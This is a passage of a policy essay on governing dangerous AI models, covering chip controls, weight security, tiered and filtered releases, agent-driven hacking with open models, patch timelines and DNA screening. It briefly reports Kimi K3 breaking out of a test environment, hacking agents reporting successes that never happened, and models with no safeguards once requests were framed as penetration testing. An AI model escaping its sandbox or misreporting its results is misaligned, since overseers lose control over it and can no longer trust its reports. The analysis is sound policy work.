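Defenders of hardware controls say that the controls can stop at data-centre chips. These have far more high-speed memory than gaming cards and fast connections to thousands of other chips, so inspectors can tell the two apart. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2025) describes how general-purpose computers became dominant as better products increased sales and growing sales led to better products. The title suggests that this cycle is ending, and AI chips are a good example of hardware built for a narrower job. The more AI depends on such chips, the easier it is to regulate them without affecting people's laptops.

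The defenders can also point to nuclear power. Two government inspectors work permanently at every American nuclear plant, and people don't see this as a step towards inspecting private homes. The defenders could add that earlier fears about locked computers mostly haven't come true. In 2002, Microsoft engineers proposed a sealed chip that would let outsiders verify what software a computer was running. Twenty years later, Doctorow conceded that nobody had built the full version and that companies had rarely used partial versions against their customers.

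Critics answer that how far restrictions extend depends on their purpose, and that preventing bioterrorism would require restricting more than data centres. They already have some evidence that restrictions spread. When the United States widened its chip controls in October 2023, the rules also covered Nvidia's best gaming card, the RTX 4090, so Nvidia made a slightly slower version for China. The rule restricted sales, not use, but it shows how easily a threshold set for data centres can cover consumer products. MIRI's draft would let the head of its technical body lower the limit on chips immediately if inaction posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. Scher and colleagues already mention a limit of 8 chips as a possible next step.

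Doctorow argues that controls generally spread because, when a popular rule fails, its supporters conclude that it didn't go far enough and add another to prop it up. He compares this to the old woman in the nursery rhyme who swallows a spider to catch a fly and then a bird to catch the spider. He also expected pressure from outside government, and in 2022 he worried that gamers would accept locked computers to keep cheats out. Since 2025, some large online games, including *Battlefield 6*, have run on a PC only if it verifies its operating system at start-up. Players can avoid this check by not playing those games, but they couldn't opt out of a law that required it.

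Much of this dispute arises because the two sides assume different goals. The defenders are right that controls can stop at industrial hardware if governments only want to oversee frontier AI. But the critics are right that controls meant to keep everyone from a fixed capability indefinitely would work only if they reached home computers. Toner notes that some people in AI safety have argued for totalitarian surveillance as a long-term solution, and advises those who don't want that not to imply it. Defenders who want only a few years' delay would have a stronger case if the rules had an end date.

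### The right to compute

In April 2025, Montana passed the first "right to compute" law. Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025) requires government actions that restrict people's ability to own or use computational resources privately for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This is close to the test that American courts apply to restrictions on the most important constitutional rights. To limit home computers, officials would have to show that the limit was needed and that it restricted no more than necessary.

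The law came from an interest in cryptocurrency as well as AI. Pluribus News' *Montana emerges as tech policy leader* traces it to the state's 2023 "right to mine" law and to the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank whose board includes the bill's sponsor. The law doesn't ban all regulation. The Mackinac Center, which supports such laws, reports in *Right to compute moves forward in other states* that Montana also requires companies to provide a way of returning an AI system to human control and to review its risks every year.

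Other states have been slower to follow. A bill in Idaho failed in committee, and New Hampshire's did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). Bills in Ohio and South Carolina were pending in March 2026. Gizmodo's *Right to Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US* objects that these laws make it harder for states and cities to regulate AI just as large companies are building data centres across the country. The objection has some force, because Montana's wording protects the owner of a warehouse full of chips as well as the owner of a laptop. A law meant only for personal machines could have used a size limit like MIRI's.

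Montana's law also protects less than its name suggests. A valid federal law overrides a state law, so Montana couldn't exempt its residents from a national licence for chips or from a treaty that Congress had put into effect. A later Montana legislature could repeal the law by an ordinary vote. The right to compute also limits only governments, so if Nvidia decided by itself to sell gaming cards that run only approved models, a buyer in Montana would have no claim under the law.

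## What can be decided before a model is released

Governments have a reason to inspect or lock people's computers only once a dangerous model is in circulation. Before the weights leave the developer, one company controls every copy. It can guard the file, give a few people access to it, change what the model can do, or refuse to publish it. All four options have drawbacks, and they protect against different people.

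### Guarding the file

Keeping a model closed achieves little if someone can steal the weights. The usual standard for protecting them comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues for RAND, an American research institute. It lists 38 ways of attacking a developer, from bribing staff to tampering with equipment before delivery. It also defines five security levels, each of which should probably stop one class of attacker and any weaker ones.

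| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate or a disloyal employee | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | A leading intelligence service on routine business | A hundred experts, a year, $10 million |
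| 5 | The most capable states, on a top-priority operation | A thousand experts, several years, $1 billion |

The middle levels consist largely of basic security practices that few companies manage to follow. The developer keeps the weights on a small number of monitored systems, reduces the number of people who can access them, and prevents any one employee from copying them alone. The top level involves isolating the weights from the internet. RAND thought in 2024 that no company could reach that level yet, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

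Anthropic gave one of the more specific public accounts of its defences when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It said it had more than 100 security controls in place, including approval by two people for access to the weights and a limit on outgoing network traffic. It aimed to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but not the most sophisticated insiders or a state that singled the company out. That is roughly RAND's level 3. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 uses RAND's levels directly, recommending level 2 for models that could give serious help with weapons and level 4 for models that could automate AI research. Those are targets and don't show what Google has achieved. No leading developer is known to have claimed level 5.

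The traffic limit is clever because it exploits the size of the file. Suppose a server writes 5,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each. It then sends customers 20 kilobytes a second, and at that rate a 1.4-terabyte file would take more than two years to copy out. A thief who controlled a thousand such servers could finish in about 19 hours, but only by using all the capacity meant for customers, who would notice. A real limit has to allow somewhat more traffic than customers normally use, so a theft could take less time than these figures suggest.

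Outsiders can check very little of this, because a developer that published the details of its defences would help attackers. Little is publicly known about break-ins either. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of the company's technology, though not the models themselves. OpenAI had not told the public. So the lack of any known theft of a frontier model's weights is only mildly reassuring.

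Strong security slows the developer's own researchers, who have to ask permission and work on isolated machines, and it limits which data centres can serve the model. RAND's levels may be becoming outdated, because they measure an operation by the number of human experts it needs. If AI agents can do part of the work, more groups can carry out a level 3 attack. A developer also has to consider the security risk from agents running on its own systems. Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg in November 2026 that Kimi K3 had broken out of a testing environment at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), although it didn't try to break into other organisations' websites.

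### Releasing a model to some people

A developer can let outsiders benefit from its weights without publishing them for everybody. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes tiers in which a model becomes more open as its developer demonstrates that it is safe. Most models would stay free to download. A frontier model that exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value would go only to vetted researchers, much as UK Biobank shares medical data. Other researchers could use a sandbox, a controlled environment where they experiment with the model without getting its weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

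Vetted downloads look like the weakest part of the scheme. Meta tried something similar with LLaMA in 2023, and the files were public in about a week. If 500 research groups each have a 0.1% chance per year of leaking a file, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. A leaked model is as useful to a criminal as a published one, whereas a leaked medical database does limited further harm once the people in it know about the leak. A sandbox avoids this problem because the researchers never hold the weights, but it restricts what they can study, and somebody has to pay for the machines.

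Özcan and colleagues want national AI safety institutes such as AISI to develop the risk thresholds and the tests. Specialists in fields such as chemical weapons would help, and so might intelligence agencies with classified knowledge of real threats. A developer could then submit a "safety case", a structured argument that links precise claims about a model to the evidence for them. Özcan and colleagues leave the institutes to decide which test results would move a model from one tier to another. That is the hardest part, and the institutes might not agree on it. Singapore's, for example, concentrates on particular applications rather than on frontier models.

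The closest thing to a working test comes from OpenAI, which delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety work. Before publishing the weights, OpenAI trained a copy of the model to be as harmful as it could in biology and hacking, then measured what that copy could do. The copy did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level. This is a much better test than asking the ordinary model dangerous questions, because anyone who downloads the weights can retrain them too. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, calls the test sensible but objects to the basis for OpenAI's decision. OpenAI had concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than models already available, a standard that changes as new models are released. Outside experts reviewed OpenAI's method, but OpenAI made the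 decision itself.

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek published a tiered policy in December 2026. The policy covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, large-scale manipulation of people, and loss of human control. The business magazine Inc. Russia describes the levels. A model weaker than the best open models in a given area is at level 1, and DeepSeek can publish it after routine checks. A model that equals or beats the best open models but trails the best closed ones is at level 2, and needs a further threat assessment and approval from an internal ethics committee. Level 3 covers any model that matches the best closed models in at least one dangerous area. DeepSeek would have to document a margin of safety before publishing the weights of such a model. If it couldn't, it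 might delay the release, limit some of the model's abilities or publish a different version. It would decide separately whether to offer the model as a service.

DeepSeek's rules are more concrete than most, but they compare a model with its rivals instead of measuring how much harm it could do. This is defensible, since publishing a model adds little danger if people can already download a better one. However, whenever a developer publishes a stronger model, level 1 grows to include more dangerous models. Level 3 may rarely apply, because open models have usually trailed closed ones by several months. DeepSeek acknowledges that its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno.

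### Removing dangerous material from the training data

A developer can also try to publish a model that lacks the dangerous ability. Training a finished model to refuse certain requests often fails once people have the weights. Users sometimes weaken such safeguards by accident while adapting a model to their own work. Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive further training, or to erase particular knowledge from a finished model, which they call unlearning. Özcan and colleagues report complaints that some of these methods damage useful abilities and others don't last, but they think it is too early to give up on the methods.

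A more promising approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, a study by researchers at EleutherAI, AISI and elsewhere. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens of text. One model was trained on unfiltered text. For the others, the researchers removed documents related to biological threats. They flagged documents with a list of technical terms, and in some versions they then used a small language model to identify which of these were about the subject. The cruder filter, which used only the list, removed about 8% of the documents. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

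The filtered models did far worse than the unfiltered one on questions about biological threats, and about as well on unrelated subjects. The researchers then trained the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, as an attacker with access to the weights might. The models still substantially resisted recovering the knowledge. By the researchers' measure, filtering withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the best existing safeguards added after initial training.

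How impressive this is depends on what the attack would cost. By the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, the longest attack took

$$6\times(6.9\times10^{9})\times(3\times10^{8})\approx1.2\times10^{19}\text{ operations,}$$

which a single H100 could do in about nine hours at the speed assumed in earlier sections. The original training run took roughly 1,800 times as much. The experiment therefore shows that filtering defeats a cheap attack that overcomes other safeguards. It doesn't tell us what a government could do with a thousand chips and a good collection of scientific papers. Still, many of the people a developer worries about have neither.

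Filtering has a more basic limit. In the same experiments, the filtered models could use the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt. A person who already has the right documents, or who connects the model to a search tool that finds them, gets around much of the protection. Filtering works best against people who don't know what to look for. The models were tiny by 2026 standards, and a larger one might infer some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology. The tests also used questions as a proxy for real danger, which nobody wants to test directly.

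*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, January 2026) extended this work by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. This reduced the models' medical ability as much as document filtering did, with less harm to neighbouring subjects. It also worked better on larger models, which is encouraging, though even the largest in the study were far smaller than frontier models. The largest filtered model was only as good at medicine as an unfiltered one trained with a 7,000th of the computing. That figure measures how much ability was missing, not how much work it would take somebody with the weights to restore it.

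Hausenloy and colleagues would make such filtering compulsory. They concede that people disagree about what counts as harmful, and that a model may need to see some harmful text to recognise it. They also point out that an unregulated model could write new training text on the forbidden subject, so an attacker would not need to collect 300 million tokens by hand.

Hacking is probably harder to filter out than biology. Instructions for producing a pathogen form a small, specialised literature, but a good programmer who has never read about hacking can work out much of it from how software behaves. The best evidence on this is a company's own test.

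### What three Chinese companies changed in autumn 2026

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 4 November. According to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, the company removed data about hacking from the model's training text and practice tasks but kept general coding. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the changes.

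The filter therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, and the released model still outperformed its predecessor. That doubling equals about 140 points on CAISI's scale of ability. On the same scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro was 460 points, or about eight months, behind GPT-5.5. If the two tests are at all comparable, which is a large assumption, Moonshot's filter set the model back by two or three months. That delay has some value, but the filter had a much smaller effect than the near-ignorance that O'Brien and colleagues achieved in biology.

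Nobody outside the company could check the figures either when Moonshot published them, because the weights weren't yet available (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Maier infers that the new model shares its base with Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, Moonshot applied the filtering after the model had already learned from the unfiltered text, which is weaker than filtering from the start. Anyone who wants the older abilities can also still download Kimi K3.

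Tencent went further with Hy4, which it launched on 4 November. It says that the only security material it used to train the model was defensive, and that it left out material on writing exploits, breaking into systems and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its finished form). Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that Tencent's specialists found no sign of a higher risk in hacking and judged that the model could not make harmful biological experiments meaningfully easier. Tencent published the weights on 20 November, along with a report on the safety tests. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *腾讯 Hy4 正式开源，混元 LLM 系列实现全量开放*, identifies the auditors as Xuanwu and Keen, two of Tencent's security laboratories. Both are well qualified, but they were assessing a model that their own company wanted to release.

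Tencent's line between attack and defence is also less clear than it sounds. The material it kept includes writing proofs of concept, short programs that demonstrate a flaw. Defenders need them to confirm that a flaw is real, but an attacker can use one as the first half of an exploit. Hy4 is fairly easy to run, because its 770 billion weights take up 385 gigabytes at 4 bits each and fit on one server of eight H100s. Outside researchers can now retrain the model and see how quickly the missing skills return, which would be much more informative than any test published so far.

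Alibaba made the most restrictive choice. It launched its flagship Qwen4-Max on 16 November as a service only, and said that smaller open-weight versions would follow. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) presents this as a break with earlier Qwen flagships, although Alibaba had also kept Qwen3-Max closed in 2025. Bloomberg's *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* mentions upgraded security measures but gives no reason for withholding the weights. TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* found no technical report or model card (a document describing a model and its tests) when it covered the launch. Safety may have been one reason for withholding the weights, but a company with a model good enough to sell also has an obvious commercial reason to do so, and the decision alone doesn't show which motive was behind it.

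Ding and Anderson connect all three changes with the export restrictions that Beijing proposed in Announcement No. 48. The timing suggests a link, but Moonshot announced its filtered model only eight days after the draft appeared. It could hardly have chosen the data, trained the model and tested it against an unfiltered version in that time, so it either knew the restrictions were coming or had begun for its own reasons. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) had noted in August that President Xi's latest speech on AI called for both openness and control. Releasing a filtered open model is a convenient way for a company to offer the government some of both.

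### What people lose when weights stay closed

Researchers lose the most when a model is closed. They can send it questions, but can't look at its internal activity, retrain it or rerun an experiment after the developer withdraws that version. Much of the work on safeguards depends on such access, including any outside test of whether filtered knowledge comes back. A sandbox could restore part of this access if the operator let researchers inspect and modify the model there.

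Restricting open models also harms privacy, because a hospital or law firm that runs one on its own machines doesn't need to send confidential records to another company, let alone another country. It can also shop around on price, and it keeps its model if somebody switches a service off, as happened with Fable 5. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that the British bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% when it moved 2,000 engineers from American closed models to Chinese open ones. The figure is Revolut's own and doesn't measure the quality of the code, but even half that saving would put a lot of pressure on the closed developers' prices.

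These losses are smaller if a developer withholds only its best model and publishes weaker ones, as Alibaba says it will. Most hospitals can do their work with a year-old model, but a researcher studying whether frontier models can deceive their testers needs the best one, since the behaviour may not exist in weaker ones. With filtering, everybody gets the weights, but defenders lose some of the same skills as attackers. A small software company that wants to test its own systems may find Hy4 less useful, while a large one can probably get a stronger closed model through a vetted programme.

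### The next developer

A developer that holds back its model accepts these drawbacks, but how much protection this provides depends on what other developers do. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make weapons. DeepSeek updated its open-weight R1 the same month. Özcan and colleagues say that R1 outscored Opus 4 on a combined set of benchmarks, and take this as an example of one company restricting what another gives away. The comparison is loose, because general benchmarks don't measure help with weapons. But in principle one developer's release can undermine another's restrictions, and this problem gets worse as the number of developers grows.

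Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this "the unilateralist's curse". Suppose that several developers each have a model which would do more harm than good if published, and that each judges the question honestly but imperfectly. The model gets out if any one of them underestimates the harm. If each has a 90% chance of judging correctly, and their errors are independent, then the chance that all of them hold back is

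$$0.9^n$$

which is 59% for five developers and 35% for ten. Careful people can therefore produce a reckless result even when none of them is reckless. Competition makes this worse, since the developer who publishes when the others hold back gets all the attention.

In practice the errors aren't independent. Companies that watch one another may adopt the same safeguards, as Tencent and Moonshot did within two weeks, but they may also relax them together. Moonshot says it aims not to release weights that extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and DeepSeek's first two levels refer to the best open models. Under either rule, one careless release allows every other company to publish an equally dangerous model.

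Outside tests suggest that other open models already have the skills that Tencent and Moonshot tried to remove. The Israeli company A Security built websites with hidden flaws, so no model could have trained on them, and compared two Chinese open-weight models with five commercial American ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, more than any other model, at 81 cents per confirmed finding. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 found 86% per run and was the only one to find every flaw at least once. The test has its own bias, because A Security was measuring how well each model worked inside its own product. It also ran each model only three times and didn't include the strongest closed models available. But a criminal who finds Hy4 unhelpful can use DeepSeek's or Z.ai's model instead. Ding and Anderson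 cite researchers at the security company CrowdStrike, who said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

Given this result, V4.1 Flash's level for cyberattacks under DeepSeek's new policy would depend on which closed models DeepSeek chooses to count as leading systems. If it counts those in A Security's comparison, V4.1 Flash would have been at level 3 and would have needed a documented margin of safety. If it counts only the most capable closed models, V4.1 Flash may have been at level 2.

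Common rules would solve more of the problem than further promises by single companies. Actualno cites an October 2026 count by SemiAnalysis, which found published safety test results for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, or about 31 models. Many of the rest were presumably small and harmless, so the share matters less than whether the 31 included the most capable models. Nine companies are also few enough for one government to deal with. China's Ministry of Commerce, which is already talking to some of the largest, could ask all nine to agree on a test that every company's models must pass before publication.

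## What can be governed after copies are out

Once a developer has published a dangerous model, governments can still act on the other things an attack needs. They can control some physical materials, put legal duties on companies that rent out computers, get weaknesses in likely targets fixed and punish attackers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang disagree with Helen Toner about whether such measures could be enough. They want to keep dangerous models scarce, while she wants to use the time before the models spread to prepare.

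### The case for keeping dangerous models scarce

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that threats of retaliation can restrain a state, but terrorists are less predictable, so governments have to limit what terrorists are able to do. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, despite limited expertise. A similar group with step-by-step help from an AI model could do far more harm.

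They think attackers would still have the advantage if everyone had the same model. A new pathogen can spread faster than anyone can develop a cure. Power and water systems often run on software that goes unpatched for years, because the system can't be shut down, the software's maker has gone out of business, or other old programs depend on it. Defenders also have to find every flaw, because an attacker needs only one. They make an exception for software that gets frequent updates, such as Chrome.

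Hendrycks and his co-authors conclude that governments should treat the most dangerous models as they treat fissile material. Sellers would report every resale of an advanced chip, and services would check the identity of customers who want help with dangerous biology. Countries would also agree not to release the weights of any model as good as an expert virologist. Hendrycks and his co-authors don't expect developers to stop a superpower from stealing their weights. They think a public release could be far worse, because terrorists are much more likely than states to make bioweapons.

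The argument relies heavily on the claim about unrepaired software, but the paper offers no measurements for it. It also never explains how the controls would keep working as the same capability gets cheaper each year. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution to malicious use" and would give time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. Toner is therefore a little harsh in reading them as wanting to stop the spread indefinitely.

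### Toner's adaptation buffer

Toner accepts most of the premises. She agrees that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier, that somebody will attempt them and that nobody is ready. But helping with an attack takes a fixed level of capability, so she thinks the controls would become both ineffective and intrusive as that level got cheaper to reach.

Toner is almost as critical of open-source advocates who stop at this point, because the attacks would still come. She proposes treating the gap between the frontier and widely available models as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. They could use it to help utilities rework their security, build the newest models into defensive software and plan for recovery. They could also prepare for biological attacks by screening DNA orders, developing vaccines that work against whole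 families of viruses and improving disease monitoring. She calls these ideas a sketch because she isn't an expert in either field.

A buffer gets longer if developers delay open releases, or if better tests help defenders see sooner what is coming. Toner supports both, so she doesn't oppose all restriction.

She also makes two large exceptions. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil, she doesn't "particularly like our chances". Even a single threat could develop faster than defenders can respond if somebody found a way to make already published models much better at hacking, or if infrastructure proved too hard to overhaul. The second exception is loss of control over AI itself, because people have long adapted to powerful tools in bad hands but have never dealt with machines more capable than themselves.

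The disagreement therefore depends mostly on whether defenders can finish preparing before the buffer runs out. The answer may differ between fields. Pilz and colleagues expect leading models to help defenders by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them, but they warn that biotechnology may greatly favour attackers. They advise governments to act early where attackers have such an advantage, if necessary by restricting the capability.

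Toner's main example is models that help novices make known pathogens. She wrote in spring 2025 that the buffer for these models had already begun, citing OpenAI's warning about its Deep Research system. Open-weight models have since surpassed that system in general ability, so the buffer has probably run out, although general ability is not the same as skill in biology.

### What attackers did with open models in autumn 2026

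The best recent evidence of misuse involves ARTEX, a free program that appeared on GitHub in July 2026. According to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, ARTEX connects to whichever AI model the user chooses and supplies hacking tools, a shared record of discoveries and a planner that divides an intrusion among several agents.

On 17 October, a Chinese-linked espionage group that the security company CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda began using ARTEX, mostly with a DeepSeek model. In 11 days it attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries and American defence companies, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). CrowdStrike confirmed attacker activity inside nine of these organisations. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) puts the number of compromised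 targets at about 140, including cases in which CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence.

The agents' speed was new. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said a person typing commands typically managed up to 40 an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. One operator could therefore pursue many targets at once.

Other attackers made similar choices. The FBI reported in November that Chinese models were the most common on attackers' ARTEX machines (The Vanguard USA, *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*, 2026). DeepSeek's Flash models led because they were capable and cheap, and showed no obvious safeguards when the user described the work as penetration testing, an authorised attempt to break into a system.

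These reports establish that criminals and spies use models whose weights are public, but they provide much less evidence of how much harm publishing the weights added. CrowdStrike's findings, as reported, don't establish whether Vapor Panda ran its own copy of DeepSeek's model or used it through a service. Attacks with ARTEX can be cheap, even though the planning agents in one intrusion read about 1.4 billion tokens. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026) reports that researchers at Check Point, another security company, found agents running large-scale ARTEX attacks for a few hundred dollars. At that price, there was little reason to buy a server. If the group did use a service, the company running it could have cut the group off, and keeping the weights secret would have made no difference.

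Infosecurity Magazine also reports that an attacker used ARTEX with a closed model, Anthropic's Claude, against South Korean financial institutions in September and October. The FBI says attacks on these institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people.

We also don't know how many of the break-ins would have happened anyway. Vapor Panda has been active since 2021, and its agents used familiar techniques. They got into a Greek government body with keys from a 2022 copy of its mail directory. The organisation had apparently never changed the keys. Check Point found that the agents still fail and report successes that never happened.

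To estimate the added harm, researchers would have to compare how many organisations the same groups broke into, and how much the victims lost, before and after the groups adopted AI. CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks run by AI agents in September and 126 in most of October. So the method is spreading quickly, but some of those attacks probably replaced ones people would have carried out by hand.

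The most destructive attack of the autumn has the weakest public link to AI. On 12 October, hackers raised the temperature in refrigerators at about 700 French supermarkets, in some cases to 50°C, and one chain lost tens of millions of euros, according to AP's *France blames Iran for a cyberattack that heated supermarket refrigerators* (2026). A month later, US Treasury Secretary Bessent said the Iranians had used a Chinese model, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent ties attacks on French fridges to Chinese AI model*. The evidence France published concerned the attackers' infrastructure and traces of Farsi, not AI. *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI* (Yin, 2026) quotes a Chinese professor's complaint that Bessent offered no public technical evidence. The article appeared in Chinese state media, but the complaint is fair.

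### Repairing software before the copies arrive

One test of Toner's strategy is how fast people repair software. Suppose a closed model learns to find a certain class of flaw in month 0. Going by the lags measured so far, an open-weight model would have the same skill between months 4 and 8, and a model that fits on a gaming card would have it between months 6 and 12, or later.

Defenders can get a head start if the developer lets them use the closed model first. Ding and Anderson report that Anthropic has done this with Mythos Preview, offering it to selected organisations for defensive work instead of releasing it generally. If one of these organisations finds a flaw and the software's maker publishes a fix in month 3, the maker's customers still have to install it.

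Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* measured how long repairs take for flaws that the US government lists as already exploited. Of the affected systems it tracked, 85% were still unrepaired 30 days after a fix became available, 47% after 60 days, 20% after 180 days, and 8% after a year. The table applies those rates to a fix published in month 3 and interpolates the values for months 6, 8 and 12.

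| Month | Event | Systems still unrepaired |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A closed model can find the flaw | All |
| 3 | The software's maker publishes a fix | All |
| 4 | Earliest open-weight equivalent | 85% |
| 6 | Earliest equivalent on a gaming card | About 38% |
| 8 | Later open-weight equivalent | About 25% |
| 12 | Later equivalent on a gaming card | About 13% |
| 15 | One year after the fix | 8% |

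On these figures, a short delay can help a lot. Postponing the open-weight model from month 4 to month 7 would reduce the share of systems still unrepaired when it is released from 85% to about 31%. The same three-month delay would help less if the model were due in month 8, reducing the share from 25% to about 15%. This supports Toner's preference for limited delays, especially when open developers are close behind.

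However, the table is too optimistic about critical infrastructure. Verizon's figures describe organisations in general, which can restart many of their computers overnight. At a power station, the unrepaired share could stay near 100% for the whole period. This part of the case for nonproliferation is plausible, though Hendrycks and his co-authors don't measure it.

Publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes a criminal's server on which agents did this for popular web applications, wrote an attack and launched it without a person's involvement. The server was connected to both frontier models and local ones. (One of Google's researchers told iTnews that there was no evidence yet of fully autonomous hacking. The two statements are compatible if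 he meant whole operations, since the server automated only part of one.)

Attackers exploit flaws faster than the organisations in Verizon's figures fix them. For flaws with public demonstration code, 88% of the exploitation that CrowdStrike (2026) observed in the first half of 2026 came within 48 hours of the code's release. An organisation that takes a month to install fixes is too slow to prevent such attacks, whether or not anyone has copied the best closed model.

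Early access for defenders therefore works best for browsers and phones, whose makers can update most users' devices within days. A small hospital doesn't need its own access to Mythos Preview if the companies that write its software have it. Early access helps the hospital little if its machines run software that is no longer maintained, and not at all if an attacker has a valid password. Changing the old keys would have protected the Greek organisation better than any model could. CrowdStrike advises defenders to change old keys, according to National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026).

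Developers of open-weight models can give defenders a head start too. Z.ai warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published GLM-5.3 in August. If the warning came only a few weeks ahead, organisations would have had time for just the quickest repairs.

Some useful preparation doesn't involve software. In early November hackers tried to heat the refrigerators at a French blood bank. MTPR's *France accuses Iran of cyber 'sabotage' in fridge attacks* (2026) reports that the staff acted fast enough to save the samples. A thermometer with its own alarm works equally well whether the attacker is a person, an open model or a closed model.

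### Screening orders for DNA

A person who wants to build a virus needs physical material as well as instructions, and usually has to buy some of it. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. These checks work the same way whether the customer's advice came from a closed model, a downloaded one or a textbook.

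Many DNA suppliers screen orders voluntarily, but the results are inconsistent. In a test approved by the FBI and made public in 2024, MIT researchers ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. Screening software also has to keep up with AI. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers showed that AI tools could redesign toxins so that the software missed many of them. After an update, it caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

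The United States came close to making screening normal. Rules that followed from President Biden's 2023 order on AI would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen their orders. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In May he told the White House science office to revise or replace the screening rules within 90 days, but the office missed the deadline. At the start of 2026, no federal law required suppliers to screen. A Senate bill introduced early that year, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, would direct the Commerce Department to require screening. The European Commission had proposed a similar requirement in December 2025.

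American screening rules became weaker during the buffer period Toner wanted governments to use, even though screening is cheap, restricts hardly anyone's freedom and was first on her list for biology. Critics of adaptation can fairly ask why governments that neglect an easy measure would manage harder ones.

Screening is most useful against engineered viruses, which probably include the worst cases. It does nothing about toxins extracted from plants, pathogens collected from nature or ordinary chemical weapons, and it can't stop a laboratory that makes its own DNA. It also does nothing about hacking, which needs no controlled material.

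### Companies that rent out models and chips

Most people who want to run a large model or thousands of agents have to rent the hardware. Some rent chips from a cloud provider and load the weights themselves, and others pay a host that already runs the model. Both the cloud provider and the host can check who a customer is, limit spending, look for strange patterns of use and close an account.

In 2025, the Russian hacking group APT28 used an AI model hosted by an outside company, as Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE* (2025) describes. The group's malware, LameHug, contained plain-language descriptions of what to do. It sent them through Hugging Face to one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models, which wrote the commands while the malware ran. Antivirus programs had little to recognise in the file, but Hugging Face could have refused the requests. If the group had run its own copy of the model,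 which has 32 billion weights and fits on a gaming graphics card, no outside company could have refused them.

Criminals can get around identity checks by stealing other people's accounts. According to SiliconANGLE, in May 2026 an attacker took over an account at a cloud company, gave it administrator privileges and completed the form in which customers explain why they need a model. The account then sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. The form did not stop this, but a limit on sudden jumps in use probably would have, without anyone reading the customer's messages.

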